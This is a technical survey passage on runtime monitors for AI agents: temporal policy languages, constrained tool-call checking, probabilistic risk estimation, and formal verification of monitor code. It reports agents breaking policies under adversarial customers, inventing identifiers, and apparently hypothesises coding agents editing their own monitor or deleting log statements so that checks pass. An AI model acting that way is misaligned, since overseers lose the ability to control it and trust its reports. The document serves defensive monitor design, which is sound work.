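In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain why a monitor for agents needs a record of earlier calls. Ordinary access control doesn't take earlier calls into account, so it can't distinguish a harmless email to an outsider from one sent after the agent has read customer records. When two agents work together, checking each agent's record separately may not be enough, even if both records are complete. For example, a bank may have to keep information about pending deals from its traders, and an advisory agent and a trading agent can together violate this requirement without either breaking a rule alone. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that the monitor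 must have access to both agents' histories.

Cedar can't express such rules because it decides each request separately. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language designed to add them. A Dogwood rule is a Cedar rule with an optional `when temporal` block, which refers to earlier events in the same session. The software that applies the policy keeps a record of permitted requests, successful responses and errors. At each new request, it searches that record for the events the block mentions. InfoQ reports that the result becomes an ordinary Cedar field and Cedar then makes the decision.

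AWS's documentation lists four operators:

- `formerly within` is true if a matching event occurred within a given period.
- `since within` is true if a condition has held ever since some event in that period.
- `count` gives the number of matching events.
- `sum` adds up one of their fields.

InfoQ gives a slightly different list for the open-source version, which leaves out `since` and includes a count of distinct values. AWS warns that `count` counts events and can't establish that they came from different callers, so the distinct count matters for a rule that requires approval from two people.

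The operator `since` can repair the airline rule about flown flights. The formula for that rule accepted any earlier check that found no flown flight, even if a later check had found one. Suppose the tool `check_flown` takes a reservation number and reports whether any flight has been flown. In Dogwood, the corrected rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
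when temporal {
  !Action::"check_flown"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.rid: context.input.rid, output.flown: true }
  since within 5m
  Action::"check_flown"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.rid: context.input.rid, output.flown: false }
};
```

The agent may cancel a reservation if a check in the last five minutes found no flown flight and no check since then has found one. The two lines with `rid` tie both checks to the reservation the agent is trying to cancel. The five-minute limit also makes the other gap in the formula less likely to matter, though a flight could still take off between the check and the cancellation. The policy needs a second rule that permits the check itself, because AWS blocks every call by default. A blocked check would leave only an error in the record, so the agent could never cancel anything.

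Cedar's automated analysis no longer works on a policy that contains these conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason, instead of extending Cedar. An engineer who revises the cancellation rule can't use Cedar's tools to find requests that the old and new versions treat differently. The engineer could also write the rule as a state machine and check it with TLC, within chosen bounds, but would then have to keep the state machine and the policy consistent.

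Checking past events also makes the monitor harder to run. Evaluation can slow down as the log grows, and correct decisions require reliable timestamps, authentic events, and a separate history for each customer. In AWS's hosted version, a policy can use at most three temporal operators and look back at most 24 hours. That window is too short to enforce "at most one refund per order", because a customer may ask for a second refund a month later. The refund system needs its own permanent record for that rule.

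Changing a temporal policy ends all open sessions, since the old history no longer matches the new rules. This is cautious, but an agent that was waiting to use an approval has to obtain it again. Before enforcing a new policy, an engineer can run it in a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

Dogwood checks a finished request. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which can intervene earlier, while the language model is still writing the tool call.

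The rules can require that one tool be called before or after another. They can also refer to earlier results and to data the tools access. For example, a shop's agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer and the order belongs to that customer. The list of calls alone doesn't show who owns the order, so the tools' developers supply small read-only functions that fetch such facts.

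A language model writes its output in pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For models whose probabilities are accessible, Agent-C works like this:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and has the model write it again.
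3. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the relevant facts and adds the call to the trace.
4. The solver Z3 checks whether the trace, possibly followed by further calls, can still satisfy the rules.
5. If it can, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C goes back to the tool name and has the model choose again, with a penalty on the choice that failed.

If several attempts fail, the agent receives an error message listing possible reasons. Claude and GPT-5 run on their providers' servers and don't expose all the probabilities, so Agent-C waits for their complete call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule.

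In step 4, Agent-C rejects a call only if no continuation could satisfy the rules, which is the same test as in the definition of safety. An unfinished trace therefore can't break a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", because the agent may still close the file. Agent-C checks these rules when the agent tries to finish, and marks the run as having ended in an error if a required action is missing. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules, but their proof doesn't cover runs that end in an error.

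The solver checks for at least one acceptable continuation, while the controllability condition requires that no uncontrollable event can break the rule. These tests can give different answers when the bank or another program can act between tool calls. For a cap on settled money, the solver's test would allow all three requests because the bank might reject one. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data behind the tools. When that assumption is false, the engineer has to write the rule in terms of events the monitor can block, as with the payment cap.

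Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as access to another person's order. Across ordinary and adversarial tasks together, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of adversarial ones. In one run it tried to refund a credit-card purchase to a PayPal account because the customer insisted, although its instructions forbade this.

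As with Soteria, perfect conformance results mostly from the design. It also depends on what the rules can detect. For rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records a confirmation. The monitor can verify that the agent recorded a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one.

The effect on useful work is more informative. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

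| Model | Retail: no monitor | Retail: Agent-C | Airline: no monitor | Airline: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

The gains are small for the strong models and large for the two Qwen models, which broke the rules far more often without enforcement. This measure doesn't count tasks completed in violation of the policy, so part of the gain comes from agents that would have finished anyway and now do so within the rules.

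Agent-C did better than the formal monitor AgentSpec in most comparisons, but not with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, where AgentSpec reached 38.7%. The checks also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds without a monitor to 480 seconds.

### Estimating risk before a rule is broken

Harm can develop even when every individual action is allowed. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen and fetching a parcel are each allowed. The rule is a safety property because a violation can't be undone, but the final step to a violation is the passing of time, which a monitor can't block. The monitor therefore has to act while the robot can still get back in time.

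An exact supervisor would need to know the longest time the robot could take to return. ProbGuard instead estimates the danger from recorded runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. Each combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those it turned the stove on in the next step, which gives a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition so that it doesn't treat a rare one as impossible.

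The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each step. The model checker PRISM uses it to compute the probability that the robot, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning, which names the rule and the risky step, to the language model's prompt.

ProbGuard's guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimate. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability $\hat{p}$ is probably close to the true probability $p$:

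$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Wang and colleagues calculate that keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the household task. Their experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results they report.

It also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, not on how the robot got there. If the robot behaves differently after an interruption and no question records interruptions, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many runs are recorded. The recorded runs also have to resemble future ones. A new language model, a different kitchen or a malicious instruction can change the probabilities. Even a perfect estimate leaves some risk, since a threshold of 90% accepts up to a 10% chance of harm.

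The threshold is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, whose control software contains no language model. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and warned of every violation between 0.01 and almost 16 seconds in advance. At 50%, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the safe runs. An estimate like this is suited to risks that can't be expressed as a rule about a single call, but it can't replace the hard limit on a payment.

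### Does blocking leave the agent able to finish?

A monitor may prevent every violation and still be useless if the agent can't find another way to do its job. The best-known evidence is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues make this one of the main findings of their survey, but they note that it rests on a single unreplicated study and give it their lowest rating for certainty.

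Sah and colleagues tested three versions of an agent on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The first version acted directly. The second divided the work into planning, acting and verifying, and the third did the same but also gave the verifier the policy's rules. They ran each version three times on every task with each model, for a total of 2,970 runs.

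The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, not a formal monitor. When it rejected an action, it gave a reason and the agent could try again, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went through. This happened in only 28 runs, so it can't explain the result.

The agents already had very low rates of safe completion without any verifier:

| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed without a violation | Verifier with policy: completed | Verifier with policy: completed without a violation |
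|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed, and it slightly raised the share completed without a violation in three of the four settings. So the figures are low because the agents were poor at these tasks and broke rules in nearly all the ones they completed, not because of blocking.

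Most of the violations were also hard for the verifier to catch. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the agent used made-up data, typically a customer or order number. The verifier had instructions to approve searches for a customer's identity, and it had no reliable way to trace where a number came from. Sah and colleagues propose having software check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. Dogwood can express this check, and one of AWS's sample policies permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned.

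Sah and colleagues also stress that agents seldom recovered after a rejection. Among the runs with a verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection but no other error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither rejections nor errors, so most of the failures after a rejection probably had little to do with the rejection. The verifier's clearest drawback was the extra computing. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent that acted directly, even when the verifier had no policy to apply, because each step needed several calls to the language model. A formal monitor avoids most of these extra calls.

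Kamath and colleagues got much better results on the same two sets of tasks. Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than both of the models Sah and colleagues used, completed about 40% of the tasks without a violation under Agent-C. The studies aren't directly comparable, since they used different software to play the customer and counted violations differently. But they show that blocking doesn't necessarily lead to a low rate of safe completion.

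The worry still deserves an answer because newer models also break procedures. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether agents establish every required fact before they take a consequential step. Agents using GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 satisfied all the conditions of a case only 61% to 66% of the time. A monitor enforcing those conditions would have to intervene often, and how the agent responded would matter a great deal.

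One remedy is to explain the refusal. Wang and colleagues' household experiment, which used the older model GPT-4o mini, compares stopping the agent with warning it at the same threshold of 90%:

| Response to predicted danger | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning preserved most of the useful work, but it left more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping did, because the agent could ignore it. A monitor with an exact rule can avoid this trade-off by blocking the forbidden call, explaining why, and letting the agent continue with something else.

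Explanations alone don't seem to be enough for weaker models. The verifier in Sah and colleagues' study gave reasons, but the agents still did badly. All the monitors that Kamath and colleagues compared returned an error message, so the messages can't explain why Agent-C did better than the others.

Another remedy is to help the agent find a permitted alternative. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan, while Agent-C has the model choose again until it produces a call that passes the check. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare two ways of choosing again. Going back to the tool name and resampling gave 42.1% safe completion on the retail tasks, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C discarded the whole call and prompted the model afresh. On the airline tasks, the figures were 39.3% and 36.7%. Conformance was 100% with both methods, so the better one improved the agent's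 work without reducing safety, though the gain is modest and comes from one small model.

The engineer also has to make sure that a permitted alternative exists. Ramadge and Wonham call a supervisor nonblocking if the system can still reach a proper end from every state the supervisor allows. A model checker can test this before the agent runs by searching for a reachable state from which no permitted calls lead to completion or to a human. Reaching a human is important because the agent sometimes ought to refuse. In one of Sah and colleagues' runs, a customer wanted a refund for a basic ticket booked more than 24 hours earlier. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the policy and passed the customer to a member of staff. The benchmark counted the task as a success.

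## Showing that the code follows the specification

TLC can show that Rule 2 never lets more than $5,000 leave the account, but it doesn't check the program that the company runs as its monitor. If a programmer types `<` instead of `<=`, or the program loses a pending transfer when it restarts, the result about Rule 2 is still true but doesn't apply to the monitor. The engineer has to show separately that the program follows the specification.

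### What refinement requires

A program has far more state than its specification, including files, buffers, network connections and the current position in the code. Abadi and Lamport (1991), in *The existence of refinement mappings*, studied the standard way to compare the two. The engineer defines a function $f$, called a refinement mapping, that translates each state of the program into a state of the specification. The mapping has to satisfy two conditions:

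1. Every initial state of the program maps to an initial state of the specification.
2. Whenever the program can step from state $s$ to state $t$, either the specification permits a step from $f(s)$ to $f(t)$, or $f(s)$ and $f(t)$ are the same.

With $C$ for the code and $s$ for any state the code can reach, that is

$$\mathit{Init}_C(s) \Rightarrow \mathit{Init}(f(s))$$

$$\mathit{Next}_C(s,t) \Rightarrow \mathit{Next}(f(s),f(t)) \,\lor\, f(s)=f(t)$$

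The second condition allows steps with no visible change because programs do many things the specification leaves out, such as allocating memory. If both conditions hold, translating any run of the program state by state gives a trace that the specification permits, so every invariant of the specification holds for the translated states.

Proving liveness takes more work, because a program that stops after its first step satisfies both conditions. The engineer also has to show that the program keeps going whenever the specification requires it.

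Sometimes the program doesn't store enough information for a mapping. If the monitor deletes old records and keeps only a total, no function can recover which transfers have settled. The engineer can then add a history variable, which records past events for the proof without affecting the program. A prophecy variable does the same for future events, which helps when a choice is made earlier in the specification than in the code. Abadi and Lamport proved that, with such variables and under three technical conditions, a mapping exists whenever the program refines the specification. Their prophecy variables were hard to use in practice. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes an easier kind.

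### A crash between the log and the bank

Suppose the monitor handles a permitted transfer in two steps. It writes an entry to a log on disk, then sends the request to the bank. The mapping uses both the log and the bank's records. A transfer is settled if the bank has paid it, pending if the bank hasn't paid but the log has an entry, and idle otherwise. In a normal run, every step matches:

| Event | Log | Bank | Status in the specification | Matching step |
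|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no entry | nothing received | idle | initial state |
| Monitor writes the entry | entry | nothing received | pending | `Request` |
| Monitor sends the request | entry | request received | pending | no change |
| Bank pays | entry | paid | settled | `Settle` |

Now suppose the monitor crashes after writing the entry and before sending the request. The log survives, so the transfer is still pending and the crash itself changes nothing visible. The difficulty comes at the restart, because the log looks the same whether the crash came just before the sending or just after it. The programmer might have the monitor do one of three things:

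- **Delete the entry.** The transfer goes from pending back to idle, and no action in the specification does that. If the request did reach the bank, the bank pays later, and the transfer jumps from idle to settled. As with late settlements under Rule 3, up to $6,000 can leave the account.
- **Send the request again.** If the bank had already received it, the bank may pay twice.
- **Leave the transfer alone.** The cap holds, but if the request never reached the bank, the transfer stays pending forever. This violates the liveness property `Resolved`. The fairness assumption said that the bank eventually settles or rejects every pending transfer, but the bank can't act on a request it never received.

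The double payment also exposes a weakness in the mapping, which records only whether the bank has paid. The transfer is already settled and stays settled after the second payment, so that payment counts as no visible change. Both conditions hold even though $4,000 has left the account for a $2,000 transfer. A mapping has to preserve whatever the property is about, here the amount of money moved. If the mapping also records the number of payments, and the specification allows only one per transfer, the second payment no longer matches any permitted step.

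A good repair is to give each transfer a unique identifier and resend it after a restart, provided the bank ignores repeated identifiers. Sending, crashing, restarting and resending then all map to no change, and the bank's single payment maps to `Settle`. Swapping the two original steps wouldn't have helped. If the monitor sends first and crashes before writing the log entry, the bank's payment again takes the transfer from idle to settled.

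### Tests generated from the model

Few engineers prove refinement for a whole program. Most look for violations of it instead, which takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In trace checking, engineers record runs of the program and look for one that the specification forbids. In test generation, they take behaviours of the specification and check that the program can follow each of them.

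For the payment monitor, a generator could start from the three transfers under Rule 2, which can run to completion in 48 different orders. Each order becomes a test in which a script plays both the agent and the bank, and the test compares the monitor's decisions with the specification's. No language model is involved. These 48 tests would miss the `<` typed in place of `<=`, because multiples of $2,000 never add up to exactly $5,000. To catch that error, the engineer needs another set of tests with a cap of, say, $4,000.

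Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, report a success with test generation at the database company MongoDB. One of its products let mobile apps edit data offline and merged the changes later. The company was rewriting the server in Go while the apps kept the old C++ code, and both versions had to resolve every conflict identically. Hirschhorn translated the most complicated merging rules, about 1,000 lines of C++ for changes to lists, into TLA+. TLC crashed when one user swapped two elements while another moved one, because the rules led to endless recursion. The C++ code had the same fault, which extensive randomised testing had missed.

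Hirschhorn then had TLC write out every state for three users who each make one change to a list of three elements. A small program turned the result into 4,913 C++ tests. The C++ code passed these tests, which exercised all 86 branches of the merging code. Engineers' 36 handwritten tests had reached 18 branches, and a fuzzer, which feeds a program random input, reached 79 after about 8 million runs. The work took one engineer four weeks.

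Hirschhorn had copied the specification from the C++ code, so the passing tests mainly show that the copy is accurate. The evidence that the rules are right comes from TLC, which checked that all users end up with the same list. Davis and colleagues point out that this is a weak property, because rules that emptied every list would satisfy it.

The method worked well here because the merging code is self-contained and a test can control the order of events. The decision-making part of a monitor is similar, since it takes a history and a proposed call and returns "permit" or "refuse". MongoDB later generated tests for its storage engine from a new TLA+ specification, which, according to slides by Demirbas, models storage as a separate module. MongoDB (2025) hopes that language models will eventually write such specifications and generate the tests by themselves.

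### Checking logs against the specification

In the same project, MongoDB's attempt at trace checking failed. Davis and Schvimer tried it on the database server, which keeps copies of the data on several machines using a protocol similar to Raft. They added logging to the server, merged the logs by timestamp and used TLC to compare the result with an existing specification. After ten weeks, they had checked five handwritten tests and one randomised test. One handwritten test passed, though Davis recalled in 2025 that the traces never matched. The randomised test ran into a known fault after four steps, so TLC could not check the remaining 2,600-plus steps.

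The server runs many threads at once, so recording a consistent state required holding several locks at the same time, sometimes in an order that could freeze the program. Solving this took about a month. The specification was also too simple. It allowed only one leader at a time, but the real server can briefly have two. Davis and colleagues added or changed 252 of its 345 lines, which raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. They expected the next specification to take almost as much work, so they stopped.

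Davis would now log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, and fix each mismatch as soon as it appears. This approach suits agents because their tool calls are already separate messages that pass through one gateway.

Later work removed the need to record everything. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, let a program log only some of the variables, and TLC works out possible values for the rest. For each line of the log, TLC tries the actions that match it and keeps the resulting states that agree with the recorded values. It accepts the trace if it can get to the last line. If $S$ is the set of behaviours that the specification allows and $T$ is the set of behaviours that fit the log, the test is

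$$S \cap T \neq \emptyset$$

When a trace fails, TLC can't give a counterexample, because no single behaviour explains the failure. It can show the longest initial part of the trace that it matched, and the engineer investigates from there.

Trace validation is weaker than refinement in two ways. It covers only recorded runs, and it accepts a log if the specification permits any way of filling in the gaps. Suppose a payment monitor should follow Rule 3, which stops counting a transfer once it fails, and its log contains the monitor's decisions but not the bank's replies. The log shows that the monitor permitted three transfers of $2,000. If the engineer lets TLC fill in unlogged failures, TLC can insert a failure of the first transfer before the third request and accept the trace. If the first transfer was still pending, the monitor made a mistake that the validation missed. Logging the bank's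 replies would reveal it.

Sparse logs also make the search longer. Cirstea and colleagues validated a log of 90 events from a program in which 16 participants agree on whether to commit a transaction. With a complete log, TLC examined 91 states. When the log contained only the names of the events, TLC's usual breadth-first search hadn't finished after an hour. A depth-first search, which can stop at the first match, examined about 557,000 states.

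They found mismatches in every program they tried, and the code wasn't always at fault. One specification forbade a node to send messages to itself, but such messages were harmless, so the engineer could relax the specification. A more serious error occurs when a program counts "ready" messages without recording who sent them. If a participant resends its message, the program counts it twice and may commit before everyone is ready. A payment monitor that keeps a running total could make the same mistake with repeated messages from the bank.

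The most thorough use of trace validation so far is at Microsoft. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, applied it to the software behind Azure Confidential Ledger, a tamper-proof record of transactions. Its servers agree on the order of transactions with a heavily modified version of Raft. The code for this agreement has 2,174 lines, and the specification has 1,134. The team combined trace validation with exhaustive model checking and with simulation, in which TLC explores random behaviours instead of all of them. They found six serious bugs before any of them affected a customer:

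| Fault in the code | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| While the group of servers was changing, votes from the old and new groups were pooled, so two leaders could win | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking |
| A leader could treat entries from an earlier leader as final too soon | Comparing the code with the specification |
| A leader could treat more entries as final after a server had rejected a message | Trace validation, then simulation |
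| A server could delete final entries because of an outdated message | Investigating traces that failed validation |
| A server could confirm entries that might not match the leader's | Trace validation while repairing the deletion fault |
| A retiring server could stop too early and leave the others stuck | Simulation with a more realistic specification |

An existing test had triggered the deletion fault, but its assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compares every recorded step with the specification, so it doesn't depend on programmers putting assertions in the right places. The bug with the earlier leader's entries shows why the specification has to stay close to the code. The team's first repair passed all the tests and went into the product. Months later, they revised the specification to represent these entries accurately, and simulation showed that the repair was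 unsafe.

Reaching a version that validated most traces took about two engineer-months, similar to MongoDB's effort. Several differences probably explain why this project succeeded. The Microsoft team already had test software that ran the agreement code one step at a time under a single clock, so adding the logging took about a day. The code was also much smaller than MongoDB's replication protocol, which has tens of thousands of lines. And Kuppe, who develops TLC, added features for trace validation as the team needed them. A second specification, about what customers can observe, took about one engineer-week to validate. So a later specification can take less work than the first, at least when it is simpler and its authors write it with the code in mind.

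### A proved model beside the production code

Cedar, the policy language used in several of the monitors above, has a stronger foundation of proofs and tests. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing its main components twice, once in Rust for speed and once as a short, readable model in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Customers run the Rust version. The team proved in Lean that the model follows Cedar's rules for deciding requests, for instance that a matching `forbid` rule always takes precedence. Then they generated millions of random policies and requests and checked that both versions gave the same answers.

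The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714, compared with 11,579 lines of Rust for the components that the model covers. Working on the proofs revealed four bugs in the validator, the program that checks policies for type errors. Random testing found 21 more. Eleven came from testing the Rust code directly, for instance by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that it hadn't changed. The other ten were differences between the model and the Rust code, with the mistake sometimes in the Rust code and sometimes in the model. In one case, the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not, a difference that could determine whether a rule about an address applies to an agent's request.

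The proofs cover every possible input to the model, but only random tests check that the Rust code matches the model. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group, and the generator never produced an input that triggered it. Random inputs are often trivial. Before the team added a better generator, 35.5% of the conditions generated in a typical run were just "true" or "false". The team now tests each component for six hours every day.

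They could have avoided the comparison by running the Lean version in production, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. They also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but judged in 2024 that the available tools couldn't handle enough of the language.

### Proving the code itself

The strongest method is to prove that the running program refines its specification. In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues did this for two distributed systems: a library that keeps copies of a service in agreement and a key-value store. They combined TLA-style refinement with Hoare logic, which proves that if certain conditions hold before a piece of code runs, others hold afterward. Real machines don't carry out each step of a protocol all at once, so the proof also had to show that treating steps as indivisible was valid, according to the *Ironfleet* project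 page. The proofs cover liveness as well as safety.

According to a summary of *IronFleet* (2015), the method and both systems took 3.7 person-years to develop, and the systems worked the first time they ran. The result has 34,000 lines of code and proof. Such proofs also need maintenance. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues proved an implementation of Raft correct with a framework called Verdi, and their paper *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016) describes having to redo proofs as inevitable.

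Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, the Verdi implementation of Raft, and a third verified system called Chapar. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none. Everywhere else, they found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
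- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

Three of the shim bugs involved saving and recovering data, and a payment monitor could easily have the same ones. Verdi deleted its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. It crashed repeatedly on restart if the last log entry was incomplete. If the operating system briefly failed to open the snapshot file, Verdi ran as if no snapshot existed and returned results that left out the operations saved in it. A monitor with that bug would not count the transfers in the snapshot, so their share of the $5,000 would become available again.

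One of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build program. When the underlying prover crashed, the build program reported that the code had passed, even if the code asserted something false. IronFleet's specification also lacked a rule that the system must carry out each request only once. The code filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they had never meant the specification to include that guarantee. For an agent that sends payments, this guarantee prevents the double payment after a crash.

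Fonseca and colleagues also counted 555 bug reports over one year for four widely used unverified systems, 12 of them for protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. It also suggests focusing most testing on the boundary of the proof. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools, which duplicate network messages and make disk operations fail, detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

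### What needs checking in an agent

The specification already lets the language model propose anything, so the model needs no refinement proof. The software that receives its proposals still has to be checked, and the right method differs from one part of that software to another.

The monitor's decisions are the easiest to check, because the same history and the same call should always give the same answer. Generated tests or a comparison with a simple model, as for Cedar, should work well. The testing that Disselkoen and colleagues describe benefits a company that writes its policy in Cedar, but it doesn't cover the company's own code for filling in each request. If that code leaves pending transfers out of the total, Cedar will evaluate the rule correctly but with the wrong total.

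The event log has to survive crashes. A practical test is to kill the monitor at every point between two writes, restart it, and check that the mapping gives a status the specification allows. The test should also include disk errors, since the snapshot bug in Verdi appeared only when the disk returned an error.

A tool wrapper is the code that turns a permitted call into a request to the bank or another service. It has to carry out exactly the call that the monitor approved. If the monitor takes 2000 to mean cents and the wrapper sends it to a bank that reads it as dollars, the monitor approves $20 and the bank pays $2,000. A wrapper that automatically retries after a timeout can pay twice even if nothing crashes. These errors are easy to overlook because the monitor and the wrapper can each look correct. The testing company Antithesis makes a similar point in *finding bugs in raft implementations*,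 which says that although Raft has a formal specification, faults come from the assumptions of the programmers, whether they are people or language models.

For most companies, it seems sensible to start with tests and trace validation and to write a proof only for the small part that decides and records payments. The effort a proof requires is probably falling, because coding agents like those in TLAPS-Bench can now write some proofs. IronFleet's 3.7 person-years is therefore likely too high an estimate for similar work today.

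### When tools and code change every week

Changing the prompt or the language model doesn't affect the safety result, because the specification contains no assumptions about either. Either change may affect how often the monitor blocks a call and how many tasks the agent finishes, so the company should measure both again.

Changes to a tool can break the mapping. Suppose the bank's payment tool starts to accept several transfers in one call, while the monitor still reads only the first. For a call with two transfers, the monitor logs one request and the bank makes two payments. If the log includes the bank's payments, the second transfer goes straight from idle to settled and TLC rejects the trace. Validation will find this only once a recorded run uses the new feature, so the monitor should also block any call with fields that its specification doesn't describe.

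This checking has to be automatic, because nobody will repeat it by hand every week. At Microsoft, engineers merged an average of 16 changes a week into the ledger software, and trace validation became part of the automatic checks. Once the specification matched the code, the team began to plan new features in the specification first. This is encouraging for agents, but the Microsoft team had good test software and had taken courses in TLA+, and a team that maintains an agent's tools may have neither.

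Microsoft leaves detailed logging out of the version of its ledger that customers run, but an agent makes relatively few tool calls and its monitor has to record them anyway. A company could therefore validate every real agent session overnight as well as the test runs, though this would reveal violations only after they had happened. Cirstea and colleagues want to study whether trace validation could run live and block unsafe steps. A system called Tether takes another approach and executes the formal policy directly, which avoids a mismatch between the policy and the monitor's code.

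Coding agents may also be able to edit the software that hosts them, including the monitor. Such an edit is an ordinary tool call, but afterwards the specification may no longer describe the program that applies the rules, so the earlier results can't be relied on. The simplest policy is to forbid these edits. If the company wants the agent to help maintain the monitor, the agent should edit a copy, and the old monitor should keep running until the new one has passed its tests and trace validation on a machine that the agent can't change.

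The specification, the mapping and the logging code need the same protection. An agent that can alter what goes into the log can make any run look permitted. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting a log statement because the validation kept failing. The bug in IronFleet's build program shows that a check can report success without checking anything. Including a trace with a known violation in every validation run would show whether the validation still rejects it.

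Finally, a new version of the monitor has to read the log that the old version wrote. If $f_{old}$ and $f_{new}$ are the mappings for the two versions, they have to agree on every saved state $s$:

$$f_{new}(s) = f_{old}(s)$$

Suppose the old version stored amounts in dollars and the new one stores them in cents. Each version refines the specification when it starts with an empty log. But if the company installs the new version while two transfers of $2,000 are pending, the new monitor reads them as $40 in total. It permits two more transfers, and $8,000 leaves the account. Tests that always begin with an empty log can't find this error, so some tests have to start the new version on a log from the old version.

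## Matching formal states to an open-ended environment

A payment monitor whose code follows its specification exactly can still make a bad decision if its records about the bank are wrong. Every formal state is a claim about the world, and that claim can be false. For example, `motor` can read "off" while the blade still spins. The problem is larger for an agent than for a door because the agent works with shells, websites, databases and people, and nobody can list everything that might happen there. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that keeps formal terms tied to their real meaning and is also sound, complete, scalable and compatible with useful work.

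### Four ways the state can mislead

The name of an action may not reveal its effects. Suppose an agent asks to run `make_report.py`, and the policy permits Python scripts in that folder. The script writes a report and sends a copy to an outside server. The monitor records the new report but no network traffic.

In other cases the monitor identifies the action correctly but lacks a relevant fact. Suppose a storage agent may delete any file more than seven years old. A customer has sued the company, and the company's lawyers have emailed staff to keep everything about the case. The monitor still permits the agent to delete an old file about the case, because it checks the file's age and has no access to the lawyers' instruction, which is only in staff email. An engineer can fix this by adding a variable that records whether a file must be kept for a lawsuit, and a way to look it up, but someone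 must first realise that the rule needs to account for lawsuits.

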